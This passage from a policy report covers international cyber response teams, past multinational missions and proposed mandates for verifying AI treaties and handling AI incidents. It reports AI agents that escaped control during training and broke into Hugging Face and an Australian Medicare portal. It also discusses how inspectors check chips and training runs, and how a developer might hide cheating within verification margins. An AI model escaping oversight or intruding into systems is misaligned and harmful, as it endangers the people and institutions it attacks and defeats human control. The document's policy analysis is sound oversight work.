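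The declaration allowed the teams to start with commercial or national tools and build a shared toolkit later, possibly with EU money. Progress on the toolkit is hard to judge because PESCO's leaflets conflict. The 2024 edition describes a common toolkit as already developed, but the 2025 edition describes the teams as using kits owned by individual members while a consortium called Cyber4De develops a common one.

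The official descriptions give no budget and do not explain how members divide travel and other costs. Each country presumably pays its own experts' salaries, since the experts keep their national jobs.

### From request to report

An activation starts with a request from a national body authorized to act for its state. In Moldova, this was the government's information technology and cyber security service. A hospital or company would presumably have to go through such a body. EU institutions, EU military and civilian missions abroad, and partner countries outside the EU can also ask for help.

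The participating states then decide. Each has a seat on the council that oversees the teams, and under the 2018 declaration every task was to require unanimous agreement. If the memorandum kept that rule, any of the twelve members can block a deployment.

Lithuania's 2019 legal analysis treats the host state's request as a sufficient legal basis for work inside the EU, without a Security Council resolution or new treaty. The analysis covers partner countries in a separate legal memo, which the public presentation only mentions.

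Next, the members choose people suited to the job and agree on terms with the host. A team may act only within the mandate of the institution that asked for it. If a country's cyber agency can examine ministries' servers but not a private bank's, the visiting team can't examine the bank's either. This rule means the host doesn't have to write a new law for foreign teams, but it also limits what a team can do when the agency that invited it has few powers.

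The experts can work on site, remotely or both. In Chisinau in October 2024, they first got to know the government's systems, then worked alongside Moldovan staff. They inspected hardware, ran penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) and watched for attacks during the voting.

Public accounts do not describe what a team gives its host at the end of a mission. A vulnerability assessment normally produces a private list of weaknesses for the network's owner, and publishing the list before the owner has fixed those weaknesses would help attackers. Governments could still publish how many systems a team tested, or what share of the serious weaknesses the host had fixed six months later.

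Under the published limits, a team can deploy only when invited and within the scope that the members agreed. Its listed tasks are managing incidents, assessing vulnerabilities and taking preventive action, and they do not include attacking the intruder's systems.

### Seven activations

These activations appear in PESCO's 2025 list, in announcements from the Lithuanian ministry and in the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment* (2026).

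| Date | Where | Task | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Ukraine | Help against cyberattacks | Members activated a team but postponed its departure |
| November 2022 | Moldova | Vulnerability assessment, partly remote | Completed, no findings published |
| March 2023 | EU training mission in Mozambique | Vulnerability assessment | Completed, no findings published |
| May 2024 | Moldova | Vulnerability assessment | Completed, no findings published |
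| June 2024 | Lithuania | Security of the European Parliament election | Completed, no findings published |
| October 2024 | Moldova | Tests of government services and election monitoring | Completed, no findings published |
| June 2026 | Armenia | Work on government networks and election monitoring | Completed on 10 June, no findings published |

Ukraine asked for help in February 2022, as Russian troops massed on its border, and the members agreed on 22 February. The European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022) calls this the first activation of a PESCO capability for a real operation. According to PESCO's 2024 leaflet, a team was ready to leave in under 24 hours. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the members postponed the trip.

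They said they were considering other ways to help, and C4ISRNET's *European Union cyber defense team deploys to aid Ukraine* (2022) had reported that remote work was an option. But no public account describes any remote help, and PESCO's 2025 list of completed activities does not include Ukraine. The episode is good evidence that a standing team can get ready quickly, but little evidence of how well one would perform during an attack.

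Of the other six activations, three were vulnerability assessments and three supported elections. Governments can schedule both kinds of work well in advance, so these deployments are weak evidence of how the teams would handle a sudden emergency. PESCO also states that the teams have "successfully reacted to cyber incidents", without naming any. Officials have called the missions successful, but the public cannot check this.

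The mission to Armenia was the largest so far. Eight countries sent experts to Yerevan for the parliamentary election of 7 June 2026, at the request of Armenia's information security agency. Latvia's contingent combined its civilian response team with a National Guard cyber battalion. The EU had also promised Armenia a Hybrid Rapid Response Team, a separate body that deals more broadly with foreign interference, according to Armenpress' *EU to deploy Hybrid Rapid Response Team to Armenia, reaffirms Kallas*.

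### A second roster, of private companies

For its parliamentary election in September 2025, Moldova got help from a newer scheme, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The Reserve is a roster of approved private companies that can respond to large incidents, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. According to Europalov's *Støtte fra EUs cybersikkerhetsreserve til Moldova* (2025), EU governments authorised the support on 14 July, about eleven weeks before the vote.

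Pup's *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* (2026) calls this the first time the EU had sent cyber experts beyond its borders to help a candidate country. That overlooks the three earlier missions to Moldova, although those experts came from a group of member states, not an EU agency. Pup also reports that a flood of hostile traffic on election day forced the authorities to block a whole hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline. No account of the Reserve's work has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it limited the damage.

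Ukraine joined the scheme in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026). The same month, an EU exercise with about 5,000 experts tested the Reserve in a simulated attack on railways and ports, according to The Brussels Times' *Rail and port attacks drive EU's first cyber defence test*.

Private companies can supply more people than national agencies can spare. But much of the expertise in AI is in the companies that build frontier models, so engineers on a roster of private responders might have to investigate a competitor's failure or their own employer's model.

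### Why Lithuania took it on

Lithuania borders Russia's Kaliningrad region and Russia's ally Belarus, and had reason to expect attacks. Its defence ministry counted 55,000 cyberattacks on the country in 2017, though such totals usually include many trivial attempts. In 2023 the defence minister, Arvydas Anušauskas, said the war in Ukraine had increased hostile cyber activity. Lithuania is a small country that might need outside help in a crisis, so it has a strong interest in organising that help beforehand.

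PESCO also encourages countries to coordinate projects in areas where they have expertise, and Lithuania chose cyber security. Vice Minister Margiris Abukevičius pointed out that EU cooperation in the field had mostly meant exchanging information. National response teams could discuss an incident through existing networks, but those networks did not send anyone to deal with it.

Leading the teams probably cost Lithuania little. It could spare a few specialists and organise meetings and exercises, though it could not have led a force like Australia's in East Timor. Other members took turns running operations, and each supplied its own people.

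In return, Lithuania gained more influence than its size would suggest. Ministers could present the teams as the first PESCO project put into practice, and the United States and Georgia took an interest. According to LRT (2025), President Gitanas Nausėda used the 2024 deployment to Moldova to propose longer-term cooperation, while acknowledging that the deployment had been tied to election day. In September 2026 Lithuania began expanding its Regional Cyber Defence Centre into an international platform for analysing threats and searching for intruders (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania expands cyber defence centre into international threat platform*, 2026).

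The United States does similar work on its own. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has sent "hunt forward" teams to look for intruders in foreign networks, also at the host's invitation. One team reached Ukraine in December 2021, more than two months before the EU team's activation, and left shortly before the invasion. Another worked in Lithuania in 2022. The United States can send a team without asking eleven partners, and it brings back samples of malicious software that help protect American networks. But the host must give a single foreign military, with its own intelligence interests, access to its systems. The European team also includes people who work for foreign governments, but they come from several countries and can watch one another. UN inspectors in Iraq apparently lacked that safeguard when only American technicians maintained their relay stations.

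### The same team at an AI incident

If Australia had invited a team like this after it learned of the Medicare breach in September 2026, the experts could have started within days, under the authority of the Australian agencies that asked for them. They could have read the portal's logs, looked for traces of the same agent in other government systems, and tested other old portals for similar weaknesses. Australia would not have needed a treaty with the United States for this.

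The team's specialists, drawn from eight countries, would then have had no more power than Australia's own investigators to demand the agent's transcript from OpenAI. A new Australian law might let a regulator request logs from foreign developers, but enforcing it against a company abroad could take far longer than the emergency. An invitation from the developer's home state would help much more, provided that state's own agencies had the right to enter the company.

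The teams' speed would carry over better to AI incidents, particularly for remote work. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two days, so a team that needed one day to prepare and another to travel would have arrived as it ended. Remote experts might have helped sooner, but only if the company and its government had already agreed how to give them access. Opening a new remote connection during an attack by an AI agent is also risky, because the agent may find and use it.

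A standing roster is probably the easiest part to copy. Governments could select experts in advance, check their security clearances, settle their legal status and have them train together every year. An AI roster would need network specialists like those on the EU team, and people who can work out from thousands of transcripts what a group of agents was trying to do. Lithuania's experience suggests allowing about three years to set this up, although an AI team could reuse much of the EU team's paperwork.

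Letting experts keep their normal jobs works when one country needs help and the others don't, but it is riskier for AI incidents. If copies of an agent broke into hospitals in six member states on the same night, each government would want its best people at home, and the shared team could lose half its staff when several countries needed it. An AI roster would need some full-time responders, or members far enough apart that one incident was unlikely to affect them all.

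## Proposed mandates for AI verification and incident response

An invitation from the affected country does not give investigators the right to enter the company that ran the AI system. Governments produced four sets of commitments and appeals on AI safety between September and November 2026. None gives anyone this right, though some propose bodies that could later receive it. Researchers have drafted a complete treaty that goes much further, with inspectors, training limits and a register of chips.

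### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents. The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

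The signatories came as close as any group of governments in 2026 to asking for an inspectorate. But an institution can "enable" verification by publishing methods and training evaluators, without inspecting anything. The signatories also left open who would fund the institution and what would happen if a state refused to let it in. The power to convene states would be useful in an emergency, but the signatories' call does not provide for a team to send after the states meet.

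Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish copy has 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed. Finland has two names because both its president and prime minister signed. The other states include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc counted 21 states a day later, either because another leader had joined or because Finland's two names were counted as two countries. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not on the Finnish list, which remained open for signature.

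### The American–Chinese channel

Later that week President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which nearly match, except that the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement uses the term AI.

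Trade negotiators run the US-China AI dialogue. According to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng set it up as part of their economic talks and had held a first session by late September. Both men have their leaders' confidence, which matters in a crisis. But neither runs an agency that could read an AI agent's logs, so each would need technical staff on call.

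Nobody has said publicly which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could also cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments.

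Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump said afterwards that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent told an American broadcaster the two had also agreed AI should never take major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. A verification team could not check compliance with it, because inspectors need a written commitment to work from.

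The channel is still worth having. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A phone call from a known official might gain them a few hours. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. During the renewed war, Sri Lanka's government similarly valued the Norwegian-led monitors as a line of communication with the other side.

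### Paris and Bridgetown

The Élysée published the text of 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as a declaration. The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, together with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to allAfrica (2026), but the list on Government.nl has only the original names.

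Companies promised more in Paris than governments did. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which is when the agents of 2026 escaped. They also agreed to support tests by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never admitted an outside evaluator could comply without changing anything.

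The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to align how they classify incidents. They want to share "material precursor signals" as well as incidents. Governments also promised whistleblowers confidential channels. Oversight stays with national authorities, so a British inspector, for example, would gain no right to visit Mistral AI in Paris.

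The Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November aimed to find practical elements of a common approach, such as comparable tests, shared terms and openness about near misses, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg. The UN and the Barbadian government did not try to negotiate rules there. António Guterres appealed for a risk framework. According to Xinhua, the summit's closing statement mainly asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. The published accounts do not list any signatories.

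Two proposals made in Bridgetown would have more force than the closing statement. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed when an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wants this to be a condition of sale. Macron wanted to make market access conditional on accepting the Paris principles. Even a small state that can't inspect a laboratory in California can refuse to buy from it. Neither measure would stop an agent that attacks from outside, as the Medicare agent did in Australia, because the victim there was not a customer using the agent.

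| Agreement or appeal | Who joined | Inspection | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission on the first list | Asks for independent evaluators and an institution to enable verification | Asks governments to share incident reports |
| US–China channel, 25–26 September | The two governments | None | A line for messages, with no published rules |
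| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies at first, more later | Companies support outside tests where appropriate | Rapid alerts, and study of a cooperation mechanism |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | No published list | Guterres asked for independent oversight | Guterres asked for openness about serious incidents |

### Demands for something firmer

On 13 October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body. The body would set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of significant incidents, which should eventually become public. The researchers also want companies to keep such models physically cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Report's *Scientists call for international body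 to oversee advanced AI* (2026) relays the Reuters account of the letter.

Their proposal is narrower than the Finnish–Norwegian one and would be easier to verify, because an inspector can trace the cables in a test room and try to reach the internet from inside, while measuring how capable a model has become is much harder. The register would also help incident response, since investigators could look up whether an agent had behaved similarly elsewhere. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the same month that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risk from rogue systems, but the act would not have helped Australia.

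On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would cover human control, incident reporting by developers, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham also said that the UK's AI Security Institute would propose international technical standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

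A day later Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an international agreement (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Hungary had already proposed placing external evaluators inside laboratories. In Washington, the companies that signed Trump's voluntary accord agreed on 3 December to aim for their independent board members to conduct a first compliance review by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An audit under that accord would produce the kind of records an international team needs, but other governments have no right to see them.

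### When an incident should go international

Most of these governments want "serious" incidents reported to them, but none of the texts defines "serious". The obvious test, cross-border harm, doesn't clearly cover the biggest incident of 2026, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. Governments could combine it with three other signs of seriousness. Applying all four to the two best-documented incidents shows where each works and what officials would need to know to use it.

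| Sign | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in another country | Unclear | Yes, though minor | Which systems the agent reached, and where |
| The agent is still active | Yes, for more than a week | No, by the time anyone noticed | Live records from whoever runs it |
| The affected state cannot get the evidence | No, once OpenAI came forward | Yes, OpenAI held it in the United States | Who ran the agent |
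| Someone could mistake it for a state's attack | Yes, until OpenAI came forward | Possibly, if Australia had seen it at the time | Whether a government ordered it |

Governments will make mistakes if they rely on any one of these signs alone. If they used a rule based on harm, they would send a team to investigate aggregate health statistics, and if they used one based on activity, they would miss every intrusion that ends before anyone sees it. The danger of mistaken blame is the best reason for a hotline, but a government can recognise that danger only if it admits that it doesn't know who is attacking.

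The number of reports is another difficulty. If officials passed every report of an AI-assisted attack to Washington and Beijing, the people receiving them would soon stop paying attention. Burnham told members of parliament that Britain's cyber security centre had received more such reports in November than in the previous six months combined. His government was treating an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, as AI-enabled, although investigators had not established who was responsible.

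A workable arrangement would need a lower threshold for notifying other states than for requesting a mission. A government might send a notice within hours when an AI agent is active outside its operator's control, even if no harm has occurred. It would request a team only if it could not contain the agent or get the evidence by itself. The signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian text also want states to meet when AI capabilities cross a threshold, even without an incident. Governments would need test results before a model's release to know when this happens, and developers hold most of those results.

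Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently gets reliable access to the information it would have to send, as Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin explain in a commentary in Delo. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the White House accord has no reporting deadlines. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

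China's government, by contrast, has ample legal power over companies, but several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's newest models or internal logs. Lee and Hedlin want each government to fix its own problems domestically, for example by having an industry association or a public agency choose and pay the auditors of American companies. They also note that developers can see much less of what happens to a model after releasing it openly.

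### What inspectors would check

To verify a limit on AI training, inspectors would have to check how many chips a country has, how much electricity its data centres use, what the chips are computing, and whether any sites are undeclared.

Counting chips is the easiest to picture. A manufacturer knows the serial number of each chip it has sold, so inspectors could draw numbers at random from the sales records and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a fraction f of the chips has gone missing and the inspectors look for n of them, the chance of discovering at least one gap is

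P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the owner of 100,000 chips secretly moved 160 of them, inspectors would need to check about 1,900 to have a 95% chance of noticing. They would also need a rule about broken chips, since otherwise the owner could claim that the missing ones had failed and been scrapped. Smuggled chips would not appear under their real owner. Renting causes a similar problem, because a company can use chips in another country without possessing any. In November the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, which suggests it sees remote access as a real risk.

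Monitoring electricity use can reveal large AI sites but not small ones. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, draws up to about 700 watts. A hall with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, plus cooling, and satellites and grid operators can detect the building, its transformers and its heat. Sixteen of them draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Power readings also can't reliably distinguish training a forbidden model from serving customers, though the pattern of use over time gives some clues.

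To let inspectors check its computing work, a developer could record what its chips did and save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on machines they trust, and compare the results. If 1% of the declared intervals are false, re-running 300 intervals picked at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false one.

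Re-running declared work has two limits. Chips that do the same calculations in a slightly different order get slightly different answers, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept, and a developer can try to hide cheating within that margin. Re-running also reveals nothing about chips that the developer left out of the declaration. To detect these chips, inspectors would need devices that monitor the traffic between machines, or a complete account of how each chip's time was used.

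In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips' networks or power supply, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the intelligence services' own work. A state that defeats one method still has to defeat the others. Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested.

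| Check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Serial numbers compared with sales records | Usable now, if manufacturers open their books |
| Power use | Meters, satellite images, heat | Usable now for large sites |
| Undeclared sites | Intelligence, whistleblowers, visits at short notice | Usable now, if the mandate allows entry |
| Declared work | Re-running samples | Needs trials at full scale |
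| Undeclared work on known chips | Network and power sensors | Needs research and secure devices |
| Chips that report on themselves | Built-in security features | Needs research and probably new hardware |

The methods that are usable now depend on access, while the others need more research. Under an agreement made in 2027, the parties could therefore count chips and close or watch whole buildings, but they could not yet reliably prevent one kind of work in a building while allowing most others. Shih and colleagues draw on lessons from past cooperation to consider what the United States and China could verify together. Joint trials of the sensors would be a modest beginning and would not require either country to limit its AI development.

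### A draft treaty

The most complete mandate proposed so far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Researchers at the institute, a Californian non-profit, believe that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more dangerous AI until it can proceed safely. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

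The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to give notice and train under supervision. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the 10²⁴ limit.

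A technical body set up by the coalition would keep the register, supervise permitted training, watch chip production and inspect the monitored facilities. It could adjust the thresholds as the technology changed. The body would collect information from whistleblowers and members' intelligence services, and members could ask it to inspect suspected undeclared sites. Members would probably request these inspections, unlike the unused challenge inspections for chemical weapons, because a few hundred chips are easier to hide than a chemical plant.

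The thresholds show how the parts fit together. The draft counts an H100 as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a cluster at the registration threshold has a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. If a training run achieves 40% of that, the time to reach the limit is

t = 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years. Even at full peak speed, which no real run achieves, it would take two. An owner who stays just under the threshold therefore can't break the training limit quickly, which is presumably why the drafters set it so low. The same cluster could reach 10²², where supervision begins, in 18 days.

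Somebody who linked ten such clusters, 160 chips in all, could reach the forbidden limit in six months. That is the number missing from the hall of 100,000 in the earlier example. Inspectors would have to account for a country's chips to within a fraction of one per cent, or find the cluster some other way. A hidden group would need engineers, power and a reason to think nobody would talk, so the interviews and whistleblower channels are as important to this treaty as the chip counts.

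The draft would do less about incidents like those of 2026. Companies had already trained the models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and a cap on new training would not remove such models. Monitors at the data centres might notice misuse, but only if their devices could distinguish an attack from ordinary customer traffic. A government that wanted both verification and emergency help would have to write a separate mandate for emergency help.

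### Secrets, politics and cheaper training

Companies would object first to the loss of trade secrets. Logs and saved copies of a model reveal how a developer trains it, and even a list of when its chips were busy would help a competitor guess its plans. Verification researchers suggest checking the declared work inside a sealed facility that both sides have examined, so that inspectors learn only whether the work followed the rules. This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on equipment that doesn't yet exist in a form rival states would trust.

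Espionage by governments is a greater risk than commercial spying. American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the UN's relay stations in Iraq to intercept army radio traffic, and stolen model weights would be worth far more. Consolidating chips in registered sites would also give every member a list of targets. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs protection against abuse and rely partly on methods that don't require access to the model, such as interviews. A first agreement would probably be safest if inspectors could examine buildings, chips and power but not the weights. Incident investigators would need more access because they have to see what the agent did.

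The American government's position is a more immediate obstacle. According to VOA, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. China says it wants the UN to have a central role. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and offer the draft as a direction for research and policy. Trump's support for minimal safeguards leaves room for smaller steps, such as exchanging test methods, which Bessent expected the November talks to cover.

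Progress in training methods would weaken any fixed limit even if every state joined. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations in three years would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, which is more than GPT-4 needed. Lowering the limit to keep up would bring smaller and smaller clusters under supervision, and eventually ordinary office equipment.

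Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes such training cheaper or the agreement harder to verify. They think their proposal would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time, but concede that later advances could undermine it. The ban would be the hardest part of the scheme to enforce. A better training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics, so inspectors would have to know what researchers at universities and companies were working on and question them about it regularly. Many governments would refuse this, even if they were willing to let foreign inspectors count their chips.

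## Why states agree to lead, and which might lead on AI

Even a mission described in a complete treaty needs a government willing to organise it. In November 1996 Canada volunteered to lead a force into eastern Zaire, and the UN Security Council authorised it within three days. Canada cancelled the mission within weeks, before any other country had put troops under its command. This case helps test theories of why states lead, because most of the evidence for those theories comes from missions that went ahead.

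### Interest, legitimacy and ties

The simplest explanation is national interest. A government leads when a crisis threatens its security, citizens or trade and it expects to gain more than it spends. If so, lead states would be victims of the crisis or their neighbours, and they would leave when the threat fades. No state would volunteer if a crisis hurt only people far from any capable state.

Katharina Coleman, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues that states that could intervene anyway go to an international organisation first because they want legitimacy. A mandate helps the lead state show other governments and its own voters that it is not fighting a private war, and it will accept delay and restrictions to get one. In *Peace enforcement through a global organisation*, Coleman (2010) argues that neither respect for international law nor a wish to share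 the burden explains well why Australia decided to lead the force in East Timor. Her theory predicts that lead states will seek a mandate even when they don't legally need one.

Marina Henke, who studies how military coalitions form, focuses on the states that join rather than lead. In *Fighting for Independence in East Timor*, she finds that few countries joined the Australian-led force unprompted. Australian officials used their diplomatic contacts to learn what each government might be willing to send, then appealed to governments one by one at the Auckland summit and the UN General Assembly. Australia had too few contacts outside the Asia-Pacific region, so it asked the United States and Britain to recruit for it. Henke argues more broadly that well-connected states build coalitions by bargaining, giving reluctant members money, equipment or favours on other matters. A coalition's size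 should therefore depend heavily on the organiser's connections and funds, and an organiser short of both will need a powerful ally.

The three accounts mostly address different questions. National interest mainly concerns whether a state volunteers to lead, Coleman's theory concerns the authority it looks for, and Henke's concerns whether others follow.

### Eastern Zaire, 1996

About a million Rwandan Hutus fled their country in 1994, most of them to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Armed men who had taken part in that year's genocide controlled some of the refugee camps. In autumn 1996 a rebellion backed by Rwanda reached the camps, and aid agencies had to leave. France and Germany called for military intervention, but neither France nor the United States would lead it, according to *Operation “Assurance”* (Hennessy, 2001), a Canadian military historian's account.

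Canadian diplomats then suggested that Canada lead. Canada had no colonial past in Africa, its forces worked in English and French, and it was an ally of the likely contributors. It also had a reputation to repair, because Canadian soldiers had tortured a Somali teenager to death during a mission in 1993. Winsor reported in *Canada attempts to regain peace image* that the government was anxious to regain the initiative in peacekeeping.

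Canada set conditions before it agreed:

- a Chapter VII mandate for humanitarian purposes
- acceptance of its leadership by the countries of the region
- a force of about 10,000, all under Canadian control and not dominated by Europeans
- large contingents from the United States, France, Italy and Britain
- an end date of 31 March 1997

By 14 November all four countries had said they would contribute. The Council adopted resolution 1080 unanimously the next day. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Establishment, for Humanitarian Purposes, of Temporary Multinational Force* (1996) reproduces the text. The resolution allowed "all necessary means" to deliver aid and help refugees return voluntarily, and it included Canada's end date. Zaire co-sponsored it, though its ambassador reserved the right to refuse troops from certain countries. The Canadian ambassador, Robert Fowler, ruled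 out disarming the militias, saying this would take a much larger force and start a war among the refugees.

Fowler also told the Council that 20 countries had committed more than 10,000 troops. Only Canada placed forces under the mission's commander, and it sent 354 of the 1,500 people it had offered. Senegal, Ethiopia and Malawi had offered battalions but needed someone to pay for them. In early December the UN Secretary-General, Boutros-Ghali (1996), reported that the trust fund for African contingents had received nothing because nobody had settled the size of the force.

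On the day of the vote, Rwanda's ambassador said that refugees were crossing into his country at 100 a minute and that the force was no longer relevant to rescuing them. About 400,000 had crossed near Goma by 22 November. Hennessy explains that Rwanda and the rebels had attacked the largest camp to settle the matter before foreign troops could arrive and interfere with their campaign against Zaire's government. The planned force therefore had an effect, though not the one Canada intended. In mid-December the contributing governments agreed that it was no longer needed. The Government of Canada's *International Steering Group agrees that Zaire multinational force no longer needed* (1996) called the planned force a catalyst that had helped break the impasse.

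Some 200,000 refugees were still camped near the border, and aid agencies wanted the mission to continue. Governments and agencies disagreed about how many more were hiding in the forests. The planners decided to count only refugees whom American or British aircraft could clearly see, so Canada, which led the mission, depended on two other states to determine how many refugees there were.

It is hard to say whether a stronger lead country would have done better. Hennessy thinks the speed of events could explain why no contingents arrived, whatever Canada's capabilities. But he also points out that missions in Bosnia, Croatia and Haiti had left Canada with few troops to spare, which weakened its position when it asked other countries for troops.

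### Eight missions compared

The table covers missions, or parts of missions, that had an identifiable lead state, so it omits the UN's own inspectors in Iraq.

| Mission and lead state | National stake | Capability | Authority | Host consent | Funding | Limits on the task | Planned exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaire 1996, Canada | Low, mainly reputation | Small force, American transport and intelligence | Security Council, Chapter VII | Yes, with reservations | Participants, plus an empty trust fund | Aid and voluntary returns, no disarmament | 31 March 1997 |
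| East Timor 1999, Australia | High | About half the force | Security Council, Chapter VII | Yes, under pressure | Participants, with help for poorer ones | Three tasks in one territory | Handover to the UN, no date |
| Sri Lanka 2002, Norway | Low, mainly reputation | Enough for up to 60 monitors, with Nordic help | Agreement between the parties | Yes, from both parties | Nordic states, ample | Observe and rule on violations | A party could leave on 14 days' notice |
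| Iraq 2003, United States | Very high | High | Military occupation | None | Mainly American | Search for banned weapons | End of the search |
| Syria 2013 (sea transport), Denmark | Low | The right ships | Security Council and a treaty | Yes, under threat | Mainly participants | Collect containers at one port | Last container out |
| MH17 2014, Netherlands | Very high | Standing investigators and prosecutors | Aviation rules and Ukraine's delegation | Yes, but separatists held the site | Mainly Dutch | Safety inquiry could not assign blame | Final report |
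| EU cyber teams since 2018, Lithuania | High | A few specialists, pooled with others | The host's request and members' agreement | Always | Members, probably | Within the powers of the agency that asked | End of each job |
| Haiti 2024, Kenya | Low, apart from American rewards | Police, but little equipment | Security Council, Chapter VII | Yes, from a weak government | Voluntary, about two-thirds arrived | Support the Haitian police | 12 months, renewable |

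Legal authority explains little about why some missions succeeded and others failed. The missions to East Timor, Haiti and Zaire all had a Chapter VII resolution and the host's consent. The Australian-led mission restored order in East Timor within weeks, the Kenyan-led mission in Haiti never exceeded half its planned strength, and the Canadian-led mission to Zaire never deployed as a force. A narrow task and a fixed end date weren't enough either, since the Zaire mission had the clearest of both.

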